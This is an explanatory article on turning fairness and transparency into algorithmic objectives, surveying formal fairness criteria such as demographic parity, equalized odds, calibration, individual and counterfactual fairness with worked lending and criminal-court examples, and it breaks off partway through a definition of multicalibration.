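# Turning fairness and transparency into algorithmic objectives

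## From moral ideals to quantities an algorithm can optimise

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to keep automated decisions from treating people unjustly, and algorithmic transparency is the study of how to make such decisions possible to understand and check. Both fields developed around predictive systems, which estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan, so that a bank, an employer, a court or a public agency can act on the estimate. Researchers in both fields take an ideal that people usually express in words, restate it as a mathematical condition, and look for an algorithm that meets the condition or comes close. The condition is narrower than the ideal, and much of the debate in these fields is about what it leaves out.

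### Training a predictive system

A lender that wants to predict repayment starts from records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, such as income and length of employment, and the outcome, written Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Engineers then choose a family of formulas with adjustable numbers in them (parameters) and a loss function, which measures how bad a single prediction is. Under squared loss, a formula that gives a 0.9 chance of repayment to someone who defaults incurs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81; had the borrower repaid, the loss would be 0.01. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss over all n records as small as possible:

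L(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The trained formula f produces a score, the predicted probability that the outcome is 1. A classifier turns the score into a yes-or-no flag, usually with a threshold. For example, it might flag everyone who scores at least 0.7.

The average error rate does not reflect how errors are distributed between groups. Kearns and Roth, in *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), point out that minorities by definition contribute less to the average, so a model that cannot fit two populations equally well will fit the larger one. Suppose 90% of the records come from one group, and a change to the model lowers that group's error rate by one percentage point while raising the other group's by eight. The overall error rate falls by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points, so training favours the change. Hiding group membership from the algorithm does not fix this, because other features usually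 reveal it, and a model without it has to fit both populations with a single formula, which can widen the gap.

### Counting the errors

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in this research, so it helps to define the basic quantities with a table. A hypothetical lender grants loans to all 200 applicants as a trial, records which ones its classifier flagged as likely to repay, and waits to see who repays.

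| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid (Y = 1) | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Did not repay (Y = 0) | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The base rate, the share of people whose outcome is 1, is 120/200, or 60%. The true positive rate, the share of repayers the classifier flagged, is 90/120, or 75%. The false positive rate, the share of defaulters it flagged, is 10/80, or 12.5%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who repaid, is 90/100, or 90%.

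The true positive rate and the positive predictive value have the same numerator but different denominators. The true positive rate matters to an applicant who would repay, because it measures how often such applicants are flagged, while the positive predictive value matters to a loan officer deciding how far to trust a flag. Most statistical fairness criteria compare such rates between protected groups, which are defined by traits such as race or sex that are suspect grounds for unequal treatment.

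Outside a trial, the lender refuses the unflagged applicants and never learns which of them would have repaid, so half of a table like this stays empty. A flag can help or harm the person who receives it. In lending it brings a loan, but in a criminal court it may mark a defendant as likely to reoffend, and a false positive may then deprive someone of their liberty.

### Objective, constraint or test

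Suppose the lender cares about the gap U between two groups' true positive rates. It can add U to the objective and minimise L + λU, where λ sets how much extra loss the lender will accept to shrink the gap. It can impose a constraint, minimising L only over formulas for which U is at most some tolerance ε. Or it can train on L alone, measure U afterwards, and decide whether the result is good enough to use. An outside auditor with no access to the training has only this last option.

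In *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), a book for general readers, Kearns and Roth favour minimising error under the constraint that the model does not violate a chosen notion of fairness or privacy "too much". They argue that a trained model will do well on the objective its designers gave it, but cannot be relied on to have any property they did not specify. They also argue that most documented cases of algorithmic bias came from standard methods applied without ill intent, so better intentions among engineers will not be enough. An optimisation procedure needs a definition of fairness before it starts, whereas courts can leave the term vague and settle hard cases as they arise.

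Kearns and Roth's model case is differential privacy, a definition of how a statistical analysis protects the people in its data. It requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, no result becomes more than about 11% likelier, so an observer can learn almost nothing from the output that depended on that one record. Kearns and Roth concede that the definition does not cover everything people mean by privacy, but it let designers prove theorems and plot how much accuracy is lost at each level of privacy. The choice of level remained a policy decision. Within about fifteen years of being proposed, differential privacy was widely used in industry and government. Kearns and Roth hope for the same with fairness, though they expect it to be messier because several reasonable definitions of fairness contradict one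 another.

### The steps, and the judgement each one takes

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call the idea being measured a construct, and they call tying it to something measurable operationalisation. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this approach to algorithms and argued that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement. The process has five steps, and the loan example can illustrate all of them.

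The lender has to choose a conception of fairness, which is a moral choice. It might hold that the same share of each group should get loans, that people who would repay should have the same chance whatever their group, or that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone. Fairness is what philosophers call an essentially contested concept, one that reasonable people understand in conflicting ways. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over formulas are often disputes about values expressed as mathematics, which makes them harder for the people affected to join. They interpret the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, as an example.

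The next step is to define the criterion. "The same chance for those who would repay" becomes "equal true positive rates", and someone must decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate. They must also consider what the formula omits. Criteria of this sort cover only what happens within one system, so equal rates among applicants don't account for people whom past refusals have discouraged from applying.

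The lender then needs a measurable stand-in for each term. "Would repay" might become "missed no payment in 24 months". A stand-in for the outcome itself is called a proxy target, and the literature contains many doubtful ones. Examples include using arrests to measure crime, the cost of care to measure the need for it, and, in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), past salary to measure the quality of an employee. Choosing a good stand-in requires knowing how the data arose and, above all, whether errors are spread evenly across groups. Even reported heights can have uneven errors. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites in which both sexes overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. An analyst who treated these errors as random noise would get the height difference between the sexes wrong.

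The algorithm's designer chooses whether to put the fairness criterion in the objective, in a constraint or in a later test, and chooses a value for λ or ε. That value determines how much predictive accuracy the lender will give up for a given gain in fairness. It cannot be derived mathematically, so choosing it is not purely an engineering decision.

Designers need to check more than whether the rates came out equal. Jacobs and Wallach first test reliability, meaning whether similar inputs give similar outputs. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of his effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a change that reflects the measure more than his teaching. They then test validity, meaning whether the number captures the construct. Agreement between tools can mislead here, because two risk scores that both rely on arrests will tend to agree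 and share the same fault. Their last test considers the consequences of using the measure. Schools that judged teachers by test scores got more teaching to the test, so the measurement changed what it measured. If a measure fails a test, the designers return to an earlier step, sometimes to the choice of conception.

### What transparency can mean

Fairness has more formal definitions than any system can satisfy at once, while transparency has hardly any. Kearns and Roth say that explainability still lacks the right definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant, and that they wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and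 uses Lipton's distinctions. In practice, people use "transparency" to mean at least three things.

One is a model that a person can follow. Lipton's strictest version, simulatability, requires that someone could take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation by hand. This depends on size more than on type. A linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree fails, and a compact neural network might do better than either. A weaker version, decomposability, asks only that each part have a plain meaning, as when a branch of a tree reads "blood pressure over 150". (Lipton also speaks of algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training method: whether, for instance, one can prove that it settles on a unique solution.)

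People also call a system transparent when it comes with after-the-fact explanations of particular decisions. A lender may tell a refused applicant that her short employment history counted most against her. Such a post-hoc explanation can be useful without showing how the model works. Lipton compares it to the reasons people give for their own choices, which reveal little about what their brains did.

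In the remaining sense, a procedure is transparent if the public can check it. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes a "transparent lottery" for choosing a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people who deliberate on policy. The organisers list, say, 1,000 possible panels and draw one at a public event. Anyone who can see the list can work out a volunteer's chance of being chosen without understanding the optimisation that produced it. If she is on 50 of the panels, her chance is 5%. Cryptography can offer a related assurance even when the rule stays secret. The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* (Max Planck Institute for Informatics) describes a protocol in which an agency commits to a decision rule in advance and later supplies zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. The public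 can then verify that every decision followed the same policy.

An agency can easily satisfy some of these senses without satisfying the others. It could publish a simple scorecard but apply it inconsistently, or prove that it applied the same formula to everyone even though the formula is secret and incomprehensible.

Lipton also argues that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective fails to match what they care about. A hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and the law together, but "typically, ethics and legality cannot be directly optimized", so people want to look inside. On this view, transparency is partly a safeguard for values that nobody has managed to formalise, and if Kearns and Roth's programme succeeded, people would need it less. They would still need some transparency, because someone who wants to contest a decision must know the grounds for it,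 however fair the system is on average.

### Fairness in testing, 1964 to 1991

Psychologists argued about fairness criteria before computer scientists did. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by bodies receiving federal funds and by employers with 15 or more staff, and ability tests immediately came under suspicion. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate that followed. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in employment as giving people with equal probabilities of success on the job unequal probabilities of being hired. He recognised that an employer can observe whether people succeed after they are hired, but never their probability of success. In the same year Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if a single prediction line, fitted to everyone, consistently puts that group's later performance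 too low, and biased towards the group if the line consistently puts it too high. She compared scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias. Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness is a property of how a test is used. He argued that the ratio of selected candidates to people who would succeed (100 to 120 in the loan table) should be the same for every group. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values without recommending them. By 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had set out what machine learning researchers now call equalized odds.

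Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that such criteria conflict. Let A be group membership, R the test score and Y the later performance, and write ρ for the correlation between two of them. Cleary's criterion then amounts to ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y), and Thorndike's to ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y). Another, which allows group and score to be related only through performance, gives ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y), and the simplest demands ρ(A,R) = 0. If group and performance correlate at 0.2, and the test correlates with performance at 0.5, the fair correlation between group and score is 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on the definition. Cleary's and Thorndike's agree only when the test predicts perfectly or when group and performance are uncorrelated. Cleary's also has an odd consequence: the worse the test predicts, the more closely its scores may track group membership and still count as fair. (The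 translation into correlations is exact only under assumptions about how the variables are distributed, as Hutchinson and Mitchell note.)

After 1976 this research nearly stopped. Several researchers had concluded that the criteria reflected conflicting values and that statistics could not determine which to choose; Petersen and Novick wanted to replace parity with an explicit weighing of social benefits. Policy developed separately. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking candidates within their own ethnic group, without public debate, and Congress banned the practice in 1991. Test designers still use a narrower technique from this research, checking for each question whether people of equal ability but from different groups have the same chance of answering correctly.

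Work on fairness in machine learning picked up from about 2011, and the COMPAS dispute of 2016 intensified it. Many of its criteria exactly match older ones. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, describe the debate as unresolved after sixty years. Research on transparency developed at the same time but largely separately, in response to unease about opaque models in medicine, finance and the courts, and to European proposals for a right to an explanation.

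### Machine ethics, the other tradition

A different group of researchers set out to build moral reasoning into machines. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems designed to follow Kant's categorical imperative or the laws of war, to add up benefits and harms, or to act as a virtuous person would. It explicitly excludes algorithmic fairness. The survey uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between an implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine programmed to count money accurately, and an explicit one, which represents ethical principles and reasons from them. Machine ethics mostly aims to build explicit agents. A loan model trained under a fairness constraint is closer to the cash machine, because people did all the moral reasoning before the model was put to use.

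*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) compares fairness research with machine ethics and finds "two largely independent communities". Fairness research comes from machine learning, deals mostly with one prediction at a time, and aims to spread errors evenly across groups. Machine ethics comes from classical artificial intelligence and deals with sequences of actions, usually through a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations and actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. In machine ethics, a system counts as ethical if its actions obey a set of rules in every situation.

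Nashed and colleagues give the example of a power company's controller that must sometimes cut power to a neighbourhood. A rule-based check would test whether each cut was permissible, and every cut might pass even if the same community lost power year after year. A fairness audit could catch that pattern, but they knew of no research on how to audit such systems. In 2023, machine ethics systems were "still largely imagined", while predictors built to fairness criteria were already in public use.

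Vocabulary also makes it harder to turn moral ideals into quantities an algorithm can optimise. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) separate ethical principles, which are rules drawn from moral philosophy, from "AI keystones", which are themes such as fairness, transparency and privacy that recur in AI guidelines. Some work now applies principles from philosophy to algorithms. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) builds the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which says to make the worst-off person's position as good as possible, into the decisions of learning agents. In two simulated harvesting scenarios, societies of these agents had higher welfare and greater fairness than societies of agents without the principle.

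## The main formal definitions of fairness

Some formal definitions of fairness compare rates between groups, some compare pairs of individuals, and others compare a person with who she would have been had her race or sex been different. A system can satisfy any one of these definitions and still be plainly unfair, in ways that depend on the definition.

In the formulas, G is a person's group, X is her other features and S is her score. Ŷ is 1 if the classifier flags her and 0 if not, so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the classifier flags.

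### Two groups and one classifier

Suppose a court uses a classifier to flag defendants as high risk. The outcome Y is 1 if a defendant reoffends after release and 0 if not. Groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each. The court releases everyone during a test period, so it learns every outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
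| Did not reoffend, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 400 | 760 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of unflagged people who reoffended | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the classifier catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But a member of A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as a member of B who would not reoffend. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides false positives by everyone flagged, not by everyone who did not reoffend, which would give 0.20 for both groups and hide the difference.)

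### Ignoring the protected trait

The simplest proposal is to leave race or sex out of the inputs. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, and legal scholars call it anti-classification. Formally, two people who differ only in the protected trait must get the same decision:

Ŷ(x) = Ŷ(x′) whenever x and x′ agree on every unprotected feature

The moral idea is that nobody should be judged by their race or sex, and American constitutional law treats government decisions based on such traits as presumptively suspect. An agency can follow a rule against using these traits without collecting any data on them, but then it cannot find out how its decisions affect each group.

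The rule of ignoring group membership fails because other features carry the same information. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own answer from his profile would not have hidden it. Features that are weak clues individually can be accurate together. If eleven features each indicate a person's group correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote among them is right about 92% of the time. If group membership helps predict the outcome, training will put weight on whatever features stand in for it, even if the model never explicitly guesses anyone's group.

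People can also exploit these correlations on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of literacy tests, which American officials used until the 1960s to keep African Americans from voting without mentioning race. A stricter version of the rule would also exclude features that stand in for protected traits, but nearly every useful feature is at least partly correlated with one, and some, such as education in hiring, are reasonable grounds for a decision.

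Ignoring a trait can harm the group this was meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. In COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A judge who detained everyone at seven and above would therefore jail some women while releasing men who posed the same risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in 2016.

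### Independence

Independence, or demographic parity, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

For a score, the whole distribution must be the same in both groups, so that equal shares of each lie above every threshold. The court's classifier fails because it flags 50% of A and 20% of B. A looser version, which some researchers link to an "80% rule" in American law, allows a gap as long as the worse-off group gets the favourable result at least 80% as often as the other. Here the favourable result is not being flagged, which happens to 50% of A and 80% of B. The ratio is 0.625, so the classifier fails this version too.

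Independence reflects the view that benefits and burdens should not follow group lines, whatever history produced the differences in people's records. It resembles the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The doctrine is narrower because it permits a disparity caused by a requirement that is necessary for the job, while independence makes no such exception. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees, because the diploma had little to do with doing the job well.

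An auditor can check independence with only the flags and the group labels, which helps when outcomes are unknown or the records of them are biased. But the criterion therefore doesn't restrict who gets flagged within each group. Suppose the court still flags 500 members of A as before, but picks 500 members of B at random. Both groups now have a flag rate of 50%, so independence holds, even though 400 of the 500 flagged members of B would not have reoffended.

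A model can accept equal shares of two groups and still treat them unfairly, even if nobody intends it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that a lender with little training data on one group may choose almost at random within that group and choose well within the other, while accepting equal shares of both. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which an employer picks unqualified minority candidates to build a case against hiring others later. Opposite biases can also cancel out. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the totals match even though the model judges the two groups by different standards.

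Independence also rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. A classifier that flagged exactly the people who would reoffend would flag 50% of A and 20% of B, the same rates as the court's imperfect classifier.

### Separation and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues wanted a criterion that a perfect predictor would always satisfy. They proposed equalized odds, which is separation applied to a classifier. Among people with the same outcome, the chance of a flag must not depend on the group:

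P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The condition requires equal true positive rates when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. The court's classifier meets it for people who reoffend (0.80 in both groups) but not for people who don't (0.20 in one group and 0.05 in the other).

Separation reflects the idea that a defendant who would stay out of trouble should not run a higher risk of wrongful detention because of her group. Hardt and colleagues also argue that it gives decision makers an incentive to improve their predictions. If a lender predicts poorly for one group, separation stops it from taking full advantage of its better accuracy in the other. The lender then bears the cost of poor prediction, which it can reduce by collecting better data.

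Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, protects only people with the favourable outcome. In lending that outcome is repayment, coded as 1, so the criterion is equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The formula needs care when being flagged harms a person. The court's classifier satisfies it, but only because it catches reoffenders equally often in both groups. Equal opportunity is supposed to protect people who would not reoffend, and for them the matching requirement is equal false positive rates. Some later papers, including Corbett-Davies and Goel's, use "equal opportunity" in this sense.

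Separation requires a score's full distribution to match across groups among people with the same outcome. Balance is a weaker condition that requires only the average score to match. Even very good forecasts can fail it. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecaster who gives every day in one city an 80% chance of rain and every day in another a 20% chance. Out of ten days, it rains on eight in the first city and two in the second, exactly as forecast. Yet the average forecast for dry days was 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. The mayor of the rainier city could complain that its dry days were just as dry as the other city's, but nobody could have told them apart from its rainy days in advance.

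Separation requires more data than independence because the auditor has to know everyone's outcome, which is seldom possible outside an experimental trial. The recorded outcome also has to be the right one. If the court uses arrests as a proxy for offending, and the police arrest members of A more readily than members of B for the same conduct, equal error rates will not correct that injustice.

With perfect records, the court could still satisfy separation perversely, by flagging another 120 members of B who would not reoffend. The false positive rate in B would rise from 40/800 to 160/800, or 0.20, and the two groups would then have the same error rates. Nobody in A would be better off, and the positive predictive value in B would fall from 0.8 to 160/320, or 0.5.

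### Sufficiency and calibration within groups

Separation compares people who turned out alike. Sufficiency compares people who looked alike to the system, and requires the outcome to be equally frequent among them in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

The moral idea is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that if a score has different evidential weight in two groups, people are treated differently because of their group. An auditor again needs scores, groups and outcomes, with enough people at each score to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

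A classifier's only "scores" are flagged and unflagged. Equal positive predictive value, also called predictive parity, covers only the flagged people. The court's classifier meets it, with a positive predictive value of 0.8 in both groups, but does not satisfy sufficiency, because 20% of the unflagged people in A reoffended, compared with 5% in B.

Now suppose the court's system reports probabilities instead of flags. It gives everyone it used to flag a score of 0.8, unflagged members of A a score of 0.2, and unflagged members of B a score of 0.05. Each number now equals the true frequency of reoffending among the people who get it. This is calibration within groups:

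P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and group g

The scores contain the same information as the original flags, plus the group difference that the flags did not show. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the scores reproduces the flags and their unequal false positive rates.

A score that satisfies sufficiency but isn't calibrated can be absurd. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of the score 1 − r, where r is a person's true risk. It satisfies sufficiency because it means the same in every group, yet it ranks the safest people as the most dangerous. Calibration within groups rules out that score but still allows a system to ignore information about individuals. The court could give everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.2, and both scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.4, the court would detain all of A, including the 500 people who would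 never reoffend, and release all of B.

Banks can do something similar without using race. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in one neighbourhood and 30% in another, and the rates are the same for Black and white borrowers within each. A bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone is calibrated for both races. If most Black applicants live in the second neighbourhood, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, even those with good credit records. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole districts. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that an inexperienced designer can produce the same result by mistakenly leaving out income and credit history.

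They favour treating people of equal risk equally instead. The court would estimate each defendant's risk as accurately as it could, using protected traits where they improve the estimate, and then apply a single threshold to everyone. If detaining someone does harm c and preventing a crime has benefit b, the court should detain people whose risk is at least c/b, so the threshold is 0.5 when the benefit is twice the harm. This assumes that a mistake is equally harmful whoever suffers it. In the court example, this rule produces the original flags, which fail both independence and separation.

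Philosophers have proposed further statistics. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as evidence that a decision maker cares less about one group. The court's ratio is 1 in both groups (100 to 100, and 40 to 40). Benjamin Eva's "base rate tracking" requires differences in average scores to match differences in base rates. Calibrated scores always meet this requirement.

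### Individual fairness

All the group criteria so far constrain averages, so an individual defendant cannot use them to complain that someone just like her got better treatment. Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition on every pair of people. It uses two distances. The first, d(x, y), measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The other, D, measures how differently the system M treats them. M gives each person a probability of each decision, and the system is fair if, for every x and y:

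D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

When the decision is yes or no, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. A strict cutoff usually breaks this rule. Applicants with credit scores of 699 and 701 are almost identical, but a cutoff of 700 rejects the first and accepts the second. To comply, the lender has to randomise near the cutoff, so that applicants' chance of a loan rises gradually with their score. Dwork and colleagues also consider a version that limits the ratio of the two chances to e^d, and show that differential privacy is a special case, with databases in place of people.

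Many systems can satisfy the condition for a given d, and the lender may choose the most profitable one. At least one always exists, because treating everyone identically satisfies the condition.

This definition formalises the old principle of treating like cases alike, but someone has to decide which cases are alike. The court's 2,000 defendants make 1,999,000 pairs, and each pair needs a distance. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric that sets these distances one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They argue that institutions already use such metrics without announcing them, as when a lender relies on credit scores or a college combines grades and test results. Machine learning can help estimate distances within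 a group, but comparing people across groups may need human insight, and disputes about discrimination are mostly about those comparisons. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes an alternative by Christina Ilvento in which a human arbiter would supply the missing distances and so would have to make the contested judgements.

Affirmative action can also be understood as a claim about the metric d. A supporter might say that d should place the strongest students in a disadvantaged group close to the strongest students elsewhere, even if their test scores are lower, because the disadvantaged students have had fewer chances to develop their abilities. In general, individual fairness guarantees approximate independence only if the two groups are close to each other under d.

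When the metric places two groups far apart, requiring similar treatment for similar people can permit blatant discrimination. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, the metric places people with good credit far from people with poor credit. Ninety per cent of the minority have poor credit, compared with 10% of the majority. A lender that wants to avoid the minority can show everyone with poor credit an advertisement hostile enough to drive them away. Similar people still get similar treatment, but the lender loses 90% of its minority customers and only 10% of the rest.

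### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid comparing different people. They compare a person's treatment with the treatment she would have received had she belonged to another group. Answering that question takes a causal model, a set of equations describing what influences what. In their example, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of one race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects:

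```
race (G) ──> red car (X) <── aggression (U) ──> accidents (Y)
```

The insurer can observe race and the car but not aggression. To see how the method works, treat X as a numerical taste for red cars and suppose that X = G + U, with G equal to 1 for the race in question and 0 for everyone else. A driver has G = 1 and X = 3. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden factor from what is known about her: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
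2. Change her race in the model to G = 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate everything that race affects: X = 0 + 2 = 2.

An insurer that prices on X alone would charge her for a 3 in the real world and a 2 in the counterfactual one, so it is unfair to her. An insurer that prices on X − G would charge her for a 2 in both. Ignoring race creates the unfairness in this case, and using race removes it. The general definition requires the predicted distribution to stay the same for any alternative group g′:

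P(Ŷ with G set to g | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ with G set to g′ | X = x, G = g)

A predictor meets this condition if it uses only variables that the protected trait does not affect. Such variables can be hard to find. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades for 21,790 American law students, and judged that race and sex influenced the students' earlier grades, entrance test scores and first-year grades. They therefore assumed a hidden variable, "knowledge", which affects all three, and used estimates of it to make predictions. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. A second fair model, with stronger assumptions, reduced the error to 0.918.

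Counterfactual fairness can reduce accuracy, but its larger drawback is the assumptions it requires. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, including data from experiments, so Kusner and colleagues call the untestable parts of a causal model conjectures. If the model is wrong, a system can satisfy the definition and still be unfair in practice. Whether a system satisfies the definition also depends on which traits are listed as protected. If the list includes an applicant's race but not her mother's, a lender could penalise applicants with Black mothers and still satisfy the definition, because changing the applicant's race in the model would not change her mother's. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list would then be at fault, because it should also include the causes of protected traits.

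A deeper objection is that race cannot be varied alone. A person's race may have affected where she grew up, which schools she attended and how teachers treated her, so it is unclear who "the same person, but of another race" would be. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes a world close to ours. That choice can determine whether a model counts as fair. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains the criterion with a loan applicant whose race changes while "all other attributes remain constant". On that reading, any model that leaves out race passes automatically, including that of the insurer that prices on car colour. Kusner and colleagues let the effects of race change too, so their definition requires more than unawareness.

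They respond to the objection by treating a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. For instance, experimenters can randomise the names on job applications and so change the race that an employer perceives. This is a good defence of some causal claims about race, but it gives less support to the full definition, which also depends on how an applicant's grades or address would have differed, something experimenters cannot learn by changing names.

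Researchers also disagree about whether the causal model adds much. Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. In tests on several datasets, two simple methods that kept the order of individuals within each group were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

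### Overlapping groups

Everyone belongs to several groups at once, and a classifier can be fair to each of them but not to their combinations. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a population divided equally by race and by sex, with a classifier that flags only Black men and white women:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
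| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The flag rates satisfy independence by race and by sex, but within each combination of race and sex, either everyone is flagged or no one is. If outcomes are unrelated to both traits, the false positive rates follow the same pattern. The problem also appears in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness methods, in later experiments by the same team, often met their targets for single traits but substantially violated them for combinations.

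Testing every combination is one response, but the number grows quickly: 18 yes-or-no traits produce 262,144 of them. Testing every conceivable subgroup is hopeless, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group consisting of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore have the auditor choose a large but structured collection of subgroups, such as all those that a combination of protected traits can describe. A classifier satisfies their version of independence if, for every subgroup g in the collection:

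P(g) × | P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g) | ≤ γ

P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, and γ is the tolerance. In the example, Black women make up a quarter of the population and their flag rate is 0, compared with 0.5 overall, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A parallel definition compares false positive rates and weights each subgroup by its share of people whose outcome is 0. The auditor needs data on every protected trait for the same individuals. Even with this data, checking a large collection of subgroups can require an impractical amount of computation in the worst case.

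Weighting by size gives small groups little protection. With γ set at 0.01, a classifier could flag every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population, against an overall rate of about 50%, and still pass, because the weighted difference is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Removing the weight would catch this but would also produce false alarms. If a classifier flags 20% of people overall, an audit with only 20 members of a subgroup could easily find two flags or six, a rate of 10% or 30%. Ferrara argues that many apparent violations in small intersectional groups are sampling noise of this kind, and proposes statistical tests that account for group size.

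Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extended calibration in a similar way. Their criterion, multicalibration, requires a score to be approximately calibrated on every set in a large collection C. For each set T in C and each score v, let T(v) be the members of T who receive the score v. Then:

| v − average true probability in T(v) | ≤ α

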